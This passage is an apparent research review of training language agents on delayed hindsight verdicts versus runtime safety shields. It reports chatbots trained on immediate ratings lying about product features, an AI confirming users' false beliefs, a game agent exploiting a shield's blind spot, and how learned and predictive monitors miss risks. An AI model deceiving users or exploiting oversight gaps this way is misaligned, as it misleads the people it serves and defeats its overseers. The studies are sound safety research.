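TraCeS, the method of Low and colleagues, needs only an accept or reject label for a run, not the cost limit behind the label. It estimates the chance that the run is still acceptable after each step. Suppose this chance is 0.95, 0.94, 0.55 and 0.54 after the first four steps. The third step multiplies it by about 0.59, while the others multiply it by nearly 1, so TraCeS assigns most of the cost to the third step. On all eight tasks in the main results, the trained policies kept the average cost below the limit.

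Gelo and colleagues also use changes in a prediction, but add a correction. Suppose a model that reads a run step by step predicts its final cost as 0.05, 0.10, 0.60 and 0.70, and the run then ends in a violation, with a cost of 1. The first three steps get costs of 0.05, 0.05 and 0.50, the amounts by which the prediction rose at each step. The last step gets 0.40, which is its increase of 0.10 plus the 0.30 gap between the final prediction and the actual cost. The four costs add up to exactly 1, the original verdict.

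Because each run's total is unchanged, each policy's expected cost is too. The same policies therefore meet the bound, and the same one is best, even if the model predicts badly, though a bad model slows learning. In simulated highway driving and robot control, the method cut violation rates roughly fivefold with no statistically significant loss of reward. It also held up better than the alternatives when the researchers moved the label marking the unsafe moment by up to 15 steps.

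The costs show which steps tend to come before violations, but Gelo and colleagues note that these steps may not cause them. If most edits to the billing module end in violations because the module was already a mess, the agent may get a high cost just for opening it. It could then lower its violation rate in an unintended way, by avoiding billing work.

These methods also need many labels. TraCeS used between about 2,700 and 5,800 labeled runs per task in the main results. At ten verdicts a week, a company would take five to eleven years to collect them. A language model has already been trained on a lot of code, so it should need fewer labels than a robot policy trained almost from scratch. In a small study with a human judge, Low and colleagues got better results than the rival methods with 100 labeled runs per trial, but the judge only had to say whether a simulated robot fell over.

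### Step-level signals for language agents

In 2026 several research groups developed ways to turn the final outcome of a language agent's run into a separate signal for each step. They worked with task success, but the idea applies equally to violations. Several of the methods build on a ratio:

chance of the action, given the outcome ÷ chance of the action beforehand

Suppose 10% of the agent's edits in some situation turn out to be violations, but 30% of the edits that paste code turn out to be violations. By Bayes' rule, pasting is three times as common among the violations as among all the edits. The ratio of these two frequencies is therefore 3, and pasting deserves extra blame. A ratio of 1 means that the action gives no information about the outcome.

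Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, estimate the ratio with the agent's own model. They show the model the successful final state, measure the probability it assigns to each action the agent took, and divide by the average for the run. This can give too much credit to an action that was obvious from the start. *RELACE* corrects for this by dividing instead by the action's probability when the model isn't shown the outcome. On WebShop, a simulated online store, a small model trained with the hindsight scores alone completed 75.8% of its tasks, compared with 79.4% for the full method.

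Both methods depend on the model's grasp of how actions lead to outcomes. That grasp may be good enough for shopping, but a model that keeps writing unmaintainable code may also be bad at recognizing which edit made it unmaintainable. RELACE describes its weights as measures of relevance, not of causal contribution. The method also needs some adapting for violations. It multiplies a run's reward by each step's weight, so in a failed run with a reward of 0, every step gets 0 regardless of its weight. A company would have to apply the weights to the cost assigned to the violation instead.

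*GraphHCA* (Zhu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) assigns credit by counting instead of relying on the model's judgment. It pools several attempts at the same task, merges the points where they reached the same state, and estimates the chance of success from each state. An action that takes the agent from a state with a 50% chance of success to one with a 75% chance gets credit of log(0.75/0.50), or about 0.41. The calculation takes less than 0.1% of the training time.

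The method assumes that an action always has the same effect in the same state, and it gives no step-level credit at a state that appears only once. Both fit poorly with a codebase, where almost every edit starts from a different version of the code. The company could run the agent eight times from one saved copy, but it would merge only one of the results. The other seven would never be exposed to real users or later feature requests, so they would never get a real hindsight judgment.

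Jiang and colleagues address the shortage of repeated states by grouping actions with similar meanings, so two differently worded searches for the name of the US president count as nearly the same action. Their method gives a step more credit if it resembles steps from successful runs. With a 7-billion-parameter model, it raised average accuracy on seven question-answering benchmarks from 39.5% under GRPO to about 44%. One version uses a fixed set of successful runs collected in advance. In a test with a smaller model, the step-level signal from those runs did almost as well without any new outcome rewards. This would help a company that has to wait months for new verdicts. For code, though, grouping by meaning could hide the small differences in input validation and error handling to which Patel and colleagues traced much of the harm.

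A company also needs to know whether its predictions are good enough to use. In *From Outcomes to Steps*, Liu, Kai and colleagues (2026) tested the usual kind of predictor, which estimates future reward. They stopped agents partway through a task, tried several next actions, and continued the task to the end several times after each one to see which was best. For decisions far from the end of the run, the predictor ranked the actions little better than chance.

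The SCALE method trains a second predictor to estimate the chance of final success and gives each step credit for changes in that estimate. It gives this credit less weight when the predictor is unreliable, and none if the predictor does no better than always guessing the average success rate. The same check would directly test premise 3. If 10% of edits are violations, always answering 0.10 gives an average squared error of 0.09. A learned cost that can't beat 0.09 on new edits has learned nothing useful from the information available at decision time.

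Four of the groups tested the same 7-billion-parameter model on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in a text-based simulation:

| Method | Success with GRPO | Success with step-level credit |
|---|---|---|
| Tan and colleagues | 77.6% | 91.4% |
| *RELACE* | 83.3% | 97.7% |
| Zhu and colleagues | 73.4% | 96.9% |
| Liu and colleagues | 77.6% | 97.4% |

The GRPO results differ by ten points for the same model and benchmark, so the table can't show which method is best. But all four gains over GRPO are large, which is good evidence for premise 2 in tasks of this kind. An ALFWorld run lasts at most about fifty steps and ends in a clear success or failure, and researchers can repeat it as often as they like. Six months of edits take much longer to judge, don't end in a clear success or failure, and can't be repeated at will.

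### When the lesson does not carry over

Sometimes the outcome depends on facts that nobody could see when the agent acted. Suppose a new tax rule turns 30% of the agent's patches into violations, and nothing in the code or the planned work showed which ones. The agent can learn the 30% rate from training but not which patches to avoid, so training can't reduce its errors below the floor set by the missing information. An acceptable patch can also turn out badly through bad luck, so a single verdict is a poor guide to whether the patch was acceptable.

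The average is still useful if the new rule breaks a smaller share of refactors than of patches. If it breaks 30% of both, the agent has no better option to learn. It can meet the 0.10 bound only by refusing two-thirds of its tasks, which cuts its average reward to 0.33. If an agent refuses more and more work after training, the company should check whether the verdicts depend on anything the agent could have known.

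In other cases the facts were visible, but nobody can tie the verdict to a particular decision, as with the module that became unworkable after 300 edits. Dividing the blame equally assigns 1/300 of it to each edit. The shares add up to the verdict, as Gelo and colleagues require, but every edit looks equally bad. The agent could lower its penalty by making fewer edits or by packing the same changes into larger ones, and neither would make the module easier to maintain.

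The company could test whether a particular edit caused a problem by running a later task on the module with and without that edit, as in the comparison by Patel and colleagues. This would provide the causal evidence that the statistical methods lack, but it fails when the harm comes from a pattern of edits. Removing one of thirty pasted copies would make almost no difference, so each copy would look harmless when tested alone.

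The agent's real mistake with the pasted copies may be that it never wrote one shared function. These methods assign credit to actions that appear in the records. If the records contain no shared function, training can make pasting less likely but has no example of the better choice to reinforce, and the agent may replace pasting with something just as bad. The engineer could supply that example by writing the function herself, and the company could then train the agent on it.

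## Experiments with feedback given after the outcome

A verdict that takes six months is worth the wait only if the agent learns something from it that it would not learn from a quick review. If an engineer rated every edit on the day it arrived, the company would have thousands of ratings within a few months. Researchers have compared early and late feedback in shopping chatbots, real conversations with Claude and a simulated produce wholesaler.

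### How an early rating can reward a lie

Developers train most chatbots partly by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, usually right after reading them, and training makes the preferred kind of answer more likely. *RLHS* studies the effects of this method when an answer's value depends on a later decision, such as which television to buy.

After talking to the chatbot, the user has some beliefs about the products. The foresight value is the utility that the user expects, given those beliefs. The hindsight value uses the beliefs of a world model instead, which is a model that predicts what will happen:

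foresight value = Σ b(s) · U(s)

hindsight value = Σ w(s) · U(s)

The sums are over possible states of the world, s, such as "this television has an 8K screen". U(s) is the utility of the user's decision in state s, and b(s) and w(s) are the probabilities that the user and the world model assign to that state. The chatbot can change b through what it tells the user, but it can't change w if the developers keep the conversation out of the world model's input.

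Suppose a customer needs an 8K television and none of the three on offer has 8K. The researchers score a purchase as −1 if it lacks the required feature and as 1 if it is the cheapest product that has it. An honest chatbot says that none of the televisions has 8K, and the customer buys nothing, which scores 0. A dishonest chatbot claims that the cheapest television has 8K, and the customer buys it, 90% sure that the claim is true. The foresight value of that purchase is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8, but its real value is −1. Feedback based on foresight therefore rewards the lie, and gives a more convincing lie a higher reward.

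In the experiments, a chatbot trained on immediate feedback told a customer that two of the three televisions had 8K, when none did. The version trained on hindsight feedback correctly said that none of them had it.

An engineer who approves an edit after reading the agent's description of it is also rating a prediction. If the company trained the agent on such approvals, the agent could get more of them by writing reassuring descriptions, without improving the code.

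### Simulated outcomes

The researchers used simulated hindsight, meaning a judgment made after seeing an outcome that a model has generated. The customer talks to the chatbot and makes a decision, the world model generates the result, and an evaluator gives feedback after seeing that result. The outcomes were simulated because letting people buy the wrong television to collect their feedback would be slow and hard to justify.

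The world model can be wrong and still be useful, because the chatbot can't influence its mistakes. If it wrongly gives the television a 30% chance of having 8K, the lie scores 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × (−1) = −0.4. That is worse than the 0 for honesty, and the chatbot can't raise it by being more persuasive. But if the world model gave the television more than a 50% chance, the lie would score above 0, so training can still reward a false claim when the world model makes the same error.

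The simulation also has to run for long enough. *RLHS* proves that stopping after N steps changes the estimated difference between two policies by at most

γ^(N+1) × (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ)

where γ is the discount factor and the rewards lie between r_min and r_max. With γ = 0.9 and rewards from 0 to 1, a lifetime of rewards is worth at most 10. The error can be as large as 3.1 after 10 steps, but no more than 0.05 after 50. This covers only the cost of stopping early, not mistakes in the simulation.

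For each type of advice, the researchers collected 10,000 comparisons to train on. A large model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer, the evaluator and the world. They also tried using the chatbot's own model, the much smaller Llama-2-7B, as the world model. These are the results for shopping advice, with both measures on a scale from −1 to 1:

| Feedback used in training | Satisfaction rating | True utility |
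|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Simulated hindsight, large world model | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Simulated hindsight, chatbot's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

A true utility of −0.71 means that at least 71% of the simulated customers bought something without the feature they needed, yet they gave almost perfect ratings. The small world model produced about 93% of the large one's improvement. That is encouraging for a company whose best simulator is its own agent, although simulating whether a television has 8K is much easier than simulating two years of feature requests.

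All the training was about shopping, but some of the honesty carried over to other tasks. On a set of tests for made-up facts, Llama-3-8B scored 0.44 before training, 0.43 after training on immediate feedback, and 0.50 after training on simulated hindsight.

### A test with 200 people

The researchers then tried two versions of Llama-3-8B on 200 people in ten shopping scenarios, with ten people per version in each scenario. Each participant received a requirement, such as 8K resolution, and asked the chatbot about features and prices. Participants then decided whether to buy and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, and everyone gave a second rating. Finally, buyers kept or returned the product, and the researchers counted a return as regret.

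| Measure | RLHF with immediate feedback | Training on simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

At first, people liked the two chatbots about equally. A developer who saw only the first row would have had no reason to prefer the second chatbot, and might have released the one that nearly two-thirds of buyers regretted listening to. This is good evidence for premise 1, that people judge violations better afterward, and for its stronger version, that the outcome itself changes the judgment.

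Early ratings correlated with true utility for the chatbot trained on hindsight, but the researchers found no significant correlation for the other chatbot. The early rating seems to have stopped being a good measure once training had aimed at it. If a company went back to training on quick ratings after hindsight training had made its agent honest, it would bring back the old incentive.

The study has clear limits. People spent about five minutes in an invented store with a requirement someone else had chosen, and they learned the outcome moments after deciding. A language model, not a person, gave the feedback used in training. The researchers compared this model with 30 participants in ten scenarios, and its preferred store matched the majority choice every time.

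A bigger limit for the argument about shields is that the chatbot could always see the full table of product features, while the customer could not. Premise 3, that decision-time information predicts violations, therefore held by design. An evaluator or a shield with the same table could have spotted the lie without waiting for any outcome. The experiment shows convincingly that training on misled evaluators is harmful, but it provides less evidence about what hindsight adds when the evaluator is already well informed.

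Hindsight training also did not remove one kind of deception. In one scenario, a customer needed a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models had them, one at $950 and one at $770. The chatbot claimed that only the $950 model did, and the customer bought it. The racks were adjustable, so the outcome looked fine, and she never learned that she could have saved $180. An evaluator who sees only how the chosen product turned out will miss this deception. The researchers also tested a version of simulated hindsight that reveals the details of every product, which solves this problem but requires the simulation to provide more information. For a maintainability review, the equivalent would be to show the engineer both how the patch turned out and the refactor that the agent could have written.

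### Approval in real conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied how people rate conversations that may harm them. They call a conversation disempowering if it leads the user to hold false beliefs, make value judgments that aren't really their own, or act against their values. A transcript rarely shows this directly, so they mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. Severe cases include an AI confirming a user's belief in a government plot, and a user handing over decisions in many areas of life.

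The researchers used Claude Opus 4.5 to classify 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025. In a test, more than 95% of its ratings were within one severity level of human labels. Severe potential for false beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. The rate was about 1 in 2,100 for value judgments and about 1 in 6,000 for actions, according to Anthropic's summary of the study. Signs that the harm had already happened appeared in 0.048% of conversations for false beliefs and 0.018% for actions.

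The data on approval come from a different sample, 563,612 interactions that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down between October 2024 and November 2025. Overall, 79.8% of these ratings were positive. The table compares the ratings of problematic conversations with that baseline:

| Type of harm | Moderate or severe potential | Signs that it had happened |
|---|---|---|
| False beliefs | Above baseline | Above baseline |
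| Value judgments | Above baseline | Below baseline |
| Actions | Above baseline | Below baseline |

Two of the rows look like the shopping study. People approve of an AI that writes their message to an ex-partner, but they approve less once they have sent the message and regretted it. The row for false beliefs is different because these users had not found out that anything was wrong. Someone who thanks the AI for convincing them of a conspiracy will still give it a good rating a month later. If a developer only asked users for their ratings later, training would keep rewarding the most convincing falsehoods. The developer would need ratings from a judge who does not share the user's belief.

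The drop in approval partly results from the definitions. The classifier counted harm to value judgments or actions only when the user expressed regret or something close to it in the conversation, and users who have just written "you made me do stupid things" are unlikely to press thumbs up. False beliefs could count even if the user expressed no regret, which may explain part of the difference between the rows.

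The data are also only correlational. The researchers did not assign users to different kinds of replies, and they could not see how the same person would have rated a more balanced answer. They compared ratings of different conversations, not one person's ratings before and after an outcome. People chose whether to leave a rating, and each rating covered a whole conversation. Users who seek agreement may also be easier to please. The researchers found the same pattern in every subject area they checked, so differences in topic probably do not fully explain it.

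Developers often train a chatbot against a preference model, which predicts which of several answers people would prefer. In a separate experiment, Sharma and colleagues used Claude to help write 360 conversations designed to elicit disempowering replies. They generated 32 replies to each and used a preference model trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers to pick the best. Choosing from more replies barely changed the share of disempowering ones. On these conversations, then, the ordinary training signal did little to discourage disempowering replies, though the model that graded replies for disempowerment was noisy and could have hidden a small effect.

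Together with the shopping study, this is fairly good evidence that early approval is a poor guide to some kinds of harm, but weaker evidence that late approval is a good guide to them.

### Consequences that take weeks

*Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes, 2026) introduces SMB Bench, a setting in which consequences arrive slowly and are hard to separate from the effects of other events. A language model does the buying for a simulated produce wholesaler for 90 days. Each morning it reads the sales records and orders from suppliers. It also writes notes to itself, because the next morning begins with a fresh conversation.

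The wholesaler has six regular customers, all restaurants and caterers. In two-thirds of the test scenarios, customers who receive less than they ordered start to order less. After three weeks of deliveries that are 10% short, the wholesaler has lost two-thirds of a customer's business. The agent can prevent this by switching on "cover", which buys any missing produce at a local market for about 2.5 times the wholesale price. On a single order, cover often looks like a waste of money, because the wholesaler pays for it the same morning but would not see the lost business until weeks later.

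Bansal and colleagues examined 323 quarters, run by nine leading models, in which customers reacted this way. In 69 of them (21.4%), the model wrote that its own short deliveries had caused the fall in orders. In only 12 (3.7%), the model also extended cover to all six customers within three days of writing this. Grok 4.7 identified its short deliveries as the cause in 26 quarters but never acted on this within three days. In one run, Claude Opus 5.5 blamed outside demand on day 33 and switched on cover on day 71.

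The 3.7% makes the models look somewhat worse than they were, because some had switched on cover early and had little left to change. GPT-6 Astra, for example, already covered 93.5% of its customers' products by day 14. The notes are also an incomplete record of the models' reasons. But in 57 of the 69 quarters where a model had worked out the cause, it did not move to full cover within three days, and early cover and incomplete notes probably don't explain all of these cases.

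In one run, Gemini 4 Argon found the cause by comparing customers with and without cover. It had covered two customers on day 2. By day 10, those two were ordering as much as before, while the other four had cut their orders by about half. The model covered the remaining four that morning. Tracing a verdict to a decision often requires this kind of comparison, which the model had set up more or less by accident.

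In all these quarters, the evidence reached the agent while it could still act, but the agent usually didn't respond to it. Similarly, agents ignored contradicting evidence in the failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied. Training might help when an agent has already identified the problem, but it isn't obvious that better shields or later verdicts would.

### Training on the final result

The researchers trained an open model, Qwen3.8-27B, with scores based on how quarters ended. They took old runs by other models, restored the business to a morning between day 60 and day 85, and had Qwen finish the quarter four times from there. An attempt scored 1 if its final profit beat that of the old run and 0 otherwise. All the attempts shared the same past and the same future random events, so a difference in profit came from the agent's decisions. This solves much of the credit assignment problem,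 at least for decisions as a group.

Training then compared each attempt with the average of its group:

advantage = (score − average score) / average score

If one attempt in four succeeds, the average is 0.25, so the success gets an advantage of 3 and each failure gets −1. If all four succeed or all four fail, there is no usable signal. Of the 16 starting points, 8 gave mixed results.

In the first of two earlier attempts, the researchers rewarded single decisions, such as how well the agent restocked onions after running out. Scores on those decisions went up, but profit over the 90 days went down. A large onion order can look right by itself while taking up storage space and cash that other products need. Judging the whole quarter worked better, and this is the closest the study comes to a direct comparison of early and late feedback.

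The researchers also tried rewarding the profit in dollars instead of a simple 1 or 0. A run that crashed counted as a loss of about $65,000, which lowered its group's average so much that the other three attempts all looked excellent, even though some had made over $3,000 less than the old run. From the same starting points, 69% of attempts reached the end of the quarter, compared with 94% under the simpler score. A company that gives a rare disaster an enormous penalty could have the same problem, because training would reward every mediocre edit that avoided the disaster.

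The final test used a business that had played no part in training. The trained and untrained versions each ran it for 12 quarters with identical instructions:

| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Reversals of customer protection per quarter | 5.8 | 1.0 |
| Quarters with a loss above $10,000 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 1 of 12 (8%) |
| Average profit per quarter | −$5,984 | −$4,495 |

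A reversal here means the agent withdrew cover partway through a quarter. In its worst quarter, the untrained version misread one normal onion order, withdrew cover 31 times in two days, and finished $13,913 down.

The extra profit averages $1,489 but is uncertain, with a standard error of $1,133 and a 95% interval from about −$700 to $3,700. Without the untrained version's worst quarter, the gap shrinks to about $770. The counts of severe losses are also tiny. On another business, which the researchers used to choose between versions, their selection rule had favored the untrained one. The fall in reversals is the most convincing result.

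The result is also narrow, because training only made the agent stick to a rule it had already been given. The instructions for both versions told it to cover every customer from the first day. Such training could still be valuable to the software company, whose agent may recognize that pasting code thirty times is bad practice and still do it.

To keep the promise, the trained agent spent $11,868 a quarter on emergency purchases at the local market, compared with $4,190 for GPT-6 Astra. For nearly 90% of that spending, wholesalers had made offers that the agent could have accepted on credit. In 5 of the 12 quarters, it ran out of money for emergency purchases at some point. It had learned to protect its customers but not to order enough stock in advance.

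The results give some support to premise 2, that someone can trace a late verdict to the decisions behind it, but only where researchers can return to an earlier state and rerun events from there. They also support premise 3, since the improved behavior carried over to an unfamiliar business. They don't test a training-time constraint, because the reward was profit and nothing limited violations.

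### The missing contest with a shield

None of these studies compares training with a shield on the same limit, so they do not test premise 4, that a shield cannot gain the same benefit. In two of the three settings, a simple shield might have done fairly well. One with access to the product table could have blocked the false claims about 8K. At the wholesaler, a shield could have refused every command to withdraw cover, which would have reduced reversals to zero without any training, but it would not have fixed the poor ordering that made cover so expensive.

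The conversations with Claude are harder for a shield to handle, because the fortieth message that an AI drafts for someone's romantic life may look as harmless as the first. Anthropic writes that its current safeguards work mainly on individual exchanges, so they may miss patterns that emerge over time. A shield could catch some of these patterns by counting, but someone would first have to decide what it should count.

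Two other systems come close to the missing experiment. In *SiLR* (2026), a single checker simulates the next step of each tool call that a language model proposes, blocks the call if the result fails its safety test, and produces graded verdicts that developers can reuse in training. The checker reaches its verdict before the action runs, so the policy learns only from information the shield already had.

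*Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (2025) starts with agents trained only to score well in text-based games. Classifiers estimate whether each available choice has some ethically relevant attribute, and the system uses these estimates to adjust the agent's probability of picking each choice, without retraining the agent. But the classifiers learned from crowdworkers' labels of single choices, and a limit on something hard to measure needs judgments made after the outcome.

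To compare training with shielding fairly, researchers would use the same set of hindsight judgments to train a policy and, separately, a shield for the original policy. They would then count violations on new tasks. They would have to compare the two at the same level of completed work, because either one can reach zero violations if nothing gets done.

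## Whether a shield can learn from hindsight or predict it

Premise 4 is that a shield cannot gain the benefit that training gets from hindsight. A company could try to get around this limit by training the shield on past verdicts or by having it forecast what an edit will lead to. Researchers have built both kinds of shield, and both prevent some violations.

### Shields that learn from mistakes

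Classical shields need somebody to write the rule and model the environment. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) replaced the written rule with examples of human judgment. A person spent about four and a half hours watching, frame by frame, as an agent learned to play a video game. Whenever the agent was about to do something unacceptable, the person substituted a safe action and the agent received a penalty. The researchers then trained a classifier to imitate the person's decisions, and the classifier took over for the remaining 12 to 24 hours of training.

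In Pong, the agent had to keep its paddle out of a zone near the bottom of the screen. In Space Invaders, it had to avoid shooting its own barriers. The classifier prevented every violation in both games. In Road Runner, the agent had to get through the first level without dying, which it could do in many ways. The classifier cut deaths there from one in 200 frames to one in 10,000.

So a shield can learn a rule that nobody has written down. But the classifier learned from human expertise rather than hindsight, because the person judged each action before its outcome. The researchers also chose only violations that a player could still avoid at the last moment. They didn't count losing a point in Pong, for example, because the mistake may have come hundreds of frames earlier.

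An early version of the Road Runner shield failed because its classifier didn't recognize the danger in the top right corner of the screen. The agent could earn more points by dying at the right moment and replaying part of the first level than by moving on to the second. After 16 million frames, it discovered that it could wait in that corner for the coyote to kill it. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting labels and retrained the classifier, and deaths fell by a factor of 20. A policy trained on a learned cost can exploit errors in the same way, so this problem doesn't favor either method.

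The cost of collecting verdicts doesn't favor either method much. Saunders and colleagues estimate it as

human time = time per label × frames per violation × violations needed

For Pong, this was 0.8 seconds × 166 × 120, or about 4.4 hours. Once the agent had learned to avoid the zone, it attempted a violation about once in 100,000 frames, so collecting the same 120 examples would have taken about 110 days. Similarly, if 2% of a coding agent's edits break the limit, engineers must review about 50 edits to find one violation, and about 500 if the agent improves to 0.2%.

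Shperberg, Liu and Stone (2022), in *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects*, built a shield that records each catastrophic action in a table, along with the situation in which the agent took it, and blocks that action whenever the same situation comes up again. This shield can use hindsight, since experts could identify the responsible action afterward, as investigators do after a plane crash. In the experiments, however, the agent learned immediately which action had been catastrophic.

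The researchers tested the shield in a small grid world, where an agent earned 10 points for reaching the goal and lost 1,000 for stepping into lava. The shielded agent never made the same mistake twice and soon learned the best route. An agent trained with the same algorithm but no shield mostly learned to stand still. Ten agents sharing one table learned the best route about ten times faster than ten agents with separate tables.

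A table like this can shorten the correction delay, because recording a mistake protects every agent at once, without retraining. But it only matches exact repeats, and a coding agent almost never sees the same codebase twice. A trained classifier can recognize similar edits, but it may also block good ones or let an old mistake through.

### Scoring the steps before a hazard

*DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, August 2026) presents a more capable learned shield. In the paper's example, an agent finds an internal file, moves it to a workspace folder, and later creates a public link to the folder's contents. Each step looks routine, but together they leak confidential data, so the shield has to judge each action in light of the whole run.

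Its training data come from finished runs in which annotators have marked the first hazardous step, meaning the first action that would cause concrete harm if it ran. The shield learns two scores. One estimates whether the proposed action is itself hazardous. The other, called prefix risk, estimates whether the run is heading toward a hazard. For the second score, the researchers work backward from the hazard and give a step that comes k steps earlier a target of

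exp(−(k − 1)/1.5), for k = 1, 2 or 3

The hazardous step has a target of 1. The three steps before it, counting backward, have targets of 1.00, 0.51 and 0.26, and earlier steps have a target of 0. This is a simple form of credit assignment that assigns blame by how close a step is to the hazard.

When the agent proposes an action, a small neural network updates a fixed-size summary of the run and predicts how the action would change it. The shield calculates both scores from the predicted summary. It also keeps two averages of the prefix risk, one that fades slowly and one over the last few steps, so that weak signs can add up. It then combines the evidence roughly as follows:

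S = 1 − (1 − w₁h)(1 − w₂m)(1 − w₃v)

Here h is the hazard score, m and v are the two averages, and the weights w set how much each of the three counts. If every weight is 1 and the three values are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, S is 0.66, which is higher than any of them.

The shield blocks the action if h passes one threshold and holds it for caution if S passes another. Lin and colleagues set these thresholds using safe runs. Suppose they have 99 safe runs and will accept false alarms on 5% of such runs. They find the highest S in each run, sort the 99 values from lowest to highest, and use the 95th as the threshold for holding an action.

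Each check takes 25 milliseconds on average, well within the one-second deadline. On SafetyDrift, a benchmark of runs in which risk builds up gradually, the shield intervened before the first hazardous step in 96.3% of unsafe runs, an average of 3.6 steps ahead. It raised false alarms on 3.7% of safe runs.

These percentages fit a test set of 27 unsafe and 27 safe runs, so 96.3% probably means 26 out of 27. With so few runs, the true rate could plausibly be as low as 81%. SafetyDrift also supplied the training data. The shield had not trained on ASSE-Security, a benchmark with more sudden hazards. On that benchmark, it intervened early in only 34.8% of unsafe runs, though it detected 77.2% of them at some point.

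The researchers also tested the shield on a working agent, GPT-5.1, in 100 cases from ASSE-Security:

| Measure | No shield | DreamGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe cases handled safely | 9 of 48 (18.75%) | 35 of 48 (72.92%) |
| Benign cases completed | 49 of 52 (94.23%) | 47 of 52 (90.38%) |

The shield prevented harm in 26 more cases but also blocked two benign ones. That is a very good tradeoff, although 13 unsafe cases still got through.

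DreamGuard is strong evidence against premise 4 in its original form. Annotators judged finished runs, and the shield uses their labels to stop new actions before they happen. The result depends heavily on history. When the researchers removed the running summary and scored each step alone, the share of safe runs in ASSE-Security that raised false alarms rose from 9.8% to 73.7%.

The three-step window is the main obstacle to using it for maintainability. If edit 12 makes a module unworkable by edit 300, the blame falls on edits 297 to 299 instead of edit 12. But the company could replace these labels with step-by-step costs from a better method, such as the one by Gelo and colleagues. Any progress in tracing verdicts to decisions helps train a shield as much as a policy.

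### Forecasting the consequences

A predictive shield is meant to work without old verdicts. In *SafePred*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (February 2026) introduced one for agents that operate a computer. In a case they observed, an agent setting up a Python project tried to change the system-wide Python version, which would have got the project running but broken other software that depended on the old version.

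SafePred uses a language model as its world model. For each proposed action, the model receives the task, the current screen, recent steps, the agent's plan and a list of safety policies. It then works through three stages:

1. It describes what will change on the screen and how the action will affect the rest of the task.
2. It lists any policies that the action would violate, which determine a risk score.
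3. If the score is above a threshold, it explains the problem and suggests a safer way to continue.

The agent then revises its plan and proposes another action, which goes through the same check. The long-term forecast is a short description of likely effects. Chen and colleagues avoided simulating every later step because errors build up with each simulated step.

With GPT-4o as the agent, SafePred raised policy compliance on the benchmark OS-Harm from 87% to 99% of tasks, and task completion from 22% to 35%. On WASP, which tests whether malicious text on a web page can hijack an agent, compliance rose from 54.8% to 97.6%.

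The evidence on long-term risks is much weaker. The researchers identified 44 OS-Harm tasks with such risks, and the agent complied on 41 of them without a shield. SafePred and a plain safety prompt each raised this to 44, but with the prompt the agent completed only one of the tasks. SafePred's reported 35% completion rate for this group seems to be its rate for all 100 tasks. Judging from the other figures, the agent completed 11 of the 44 with SafePred and 10 without it.

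These tasks also involve problems a careful reader can spot right away, such as plaintext passwords or insecure code. Nobody waited to see whether the predicted harm would occur. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that existing benchmarks rarely include delayed or cumulative harm.

Even a perfect forecaster would be subject to the error floor, because it would forecast from information available at decision time. Forecasting can only help a shield make better use of that information. That could still be valuable, since agents often ignored available evidence in the failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied.

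### A diagnosis of predictive shields

*Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, November 2026) examined where such shields go wrong. It compared agents with no forecasts, agents that could ask for a forecast but were free to ignore it, and agents whose actions had to pass a gate based on the forecast. The tests covered digital office work and simulated household tasks.

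Optional forecasts helped little. In the office tasks, they lowered the safety score for two of the four agents. Agents usually changed their next action after asking for a forecast, but this corrected an unsafe action in at most 20% of recorded cases.

The gate did better, but unevenly. Each cell shows the result without forecasts and then with the gate, on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Agent | Office tasks: safety | Office tasks: completion | Household tasks: safe successes |
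|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 → 85.1 | 83.6 → 82.4 | 23.0 → 22.4 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 69.5 → 72.2 | 88.1 → 88.2 | 20.4 → 33.0 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 → 74.5 | 85.7 → 77.3 | 28.3 → 21.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 72.5 → 78.3 | 89.8 → 85.2 | 27.5 → 26.0 |

The gate made all four agents safer at office work, but three of them completed less of it. Only Gemini safely completed more household tasks with the gate. The gate also used 6.31 times as many tokens (the pieces of text that a model processes) per office task and 3.15 times as many per household task. A company would pay for these extra tokens even on harmless edits.

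The results are uneven partly because the forecasts miss many risks. Zhao and colleagues measured recall, the share of risky actions that a forecaster identifies. If 10 of 100 actions are risky, a forecaster that calls them all safe is 90% accurate but has zero recall. For several models, recall fell sharply when they had to predict the risk of a later action instead of the current one, even though accuracy stayed fairly steady. The furthest forecasts in the study looked six actions ahead, counting the current one, whereas the consequences of a billing edit may come six months and hundreds of actions later.

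The researchers then corrupted the forecasts to see whether their content mattered. These are the office results for Qwen3.5-27B:

| Feedback | Safety | Completion |
|---|---|---|
| No forecast or gate | 76.8 | 83.6 |
| Normal forecast | 85.1 | 82.4 |
| Explanation replaced with unrelated text | 88.6 | 71.9 |
| Risk verdict reversed | 90.1 | 13.7 |
| Result of running the action in a copy | 84.7 | 78.3 |

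The safety gain survived when the explanation was nonsense. The gate still had the original risk verdict and could use it to block actions, and the agent lost only the reasons and the suggested alternatives. So a correct refusal can make an agent safer without a useful explanation, but the agent needs the explanation to get its work done. With Gemini, though, unrelated text reduced both safety and completion.

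Reversing the verdict is a better test of whether the forecast matters. It produced the highest safety score in the table but ruined the agent's work. Most actions are harmless, so a gate with reversed verdicts presumably blocks most of them, and the agent does too little to break many rules. We can therefore tell very little about a shield from its safety score alone.

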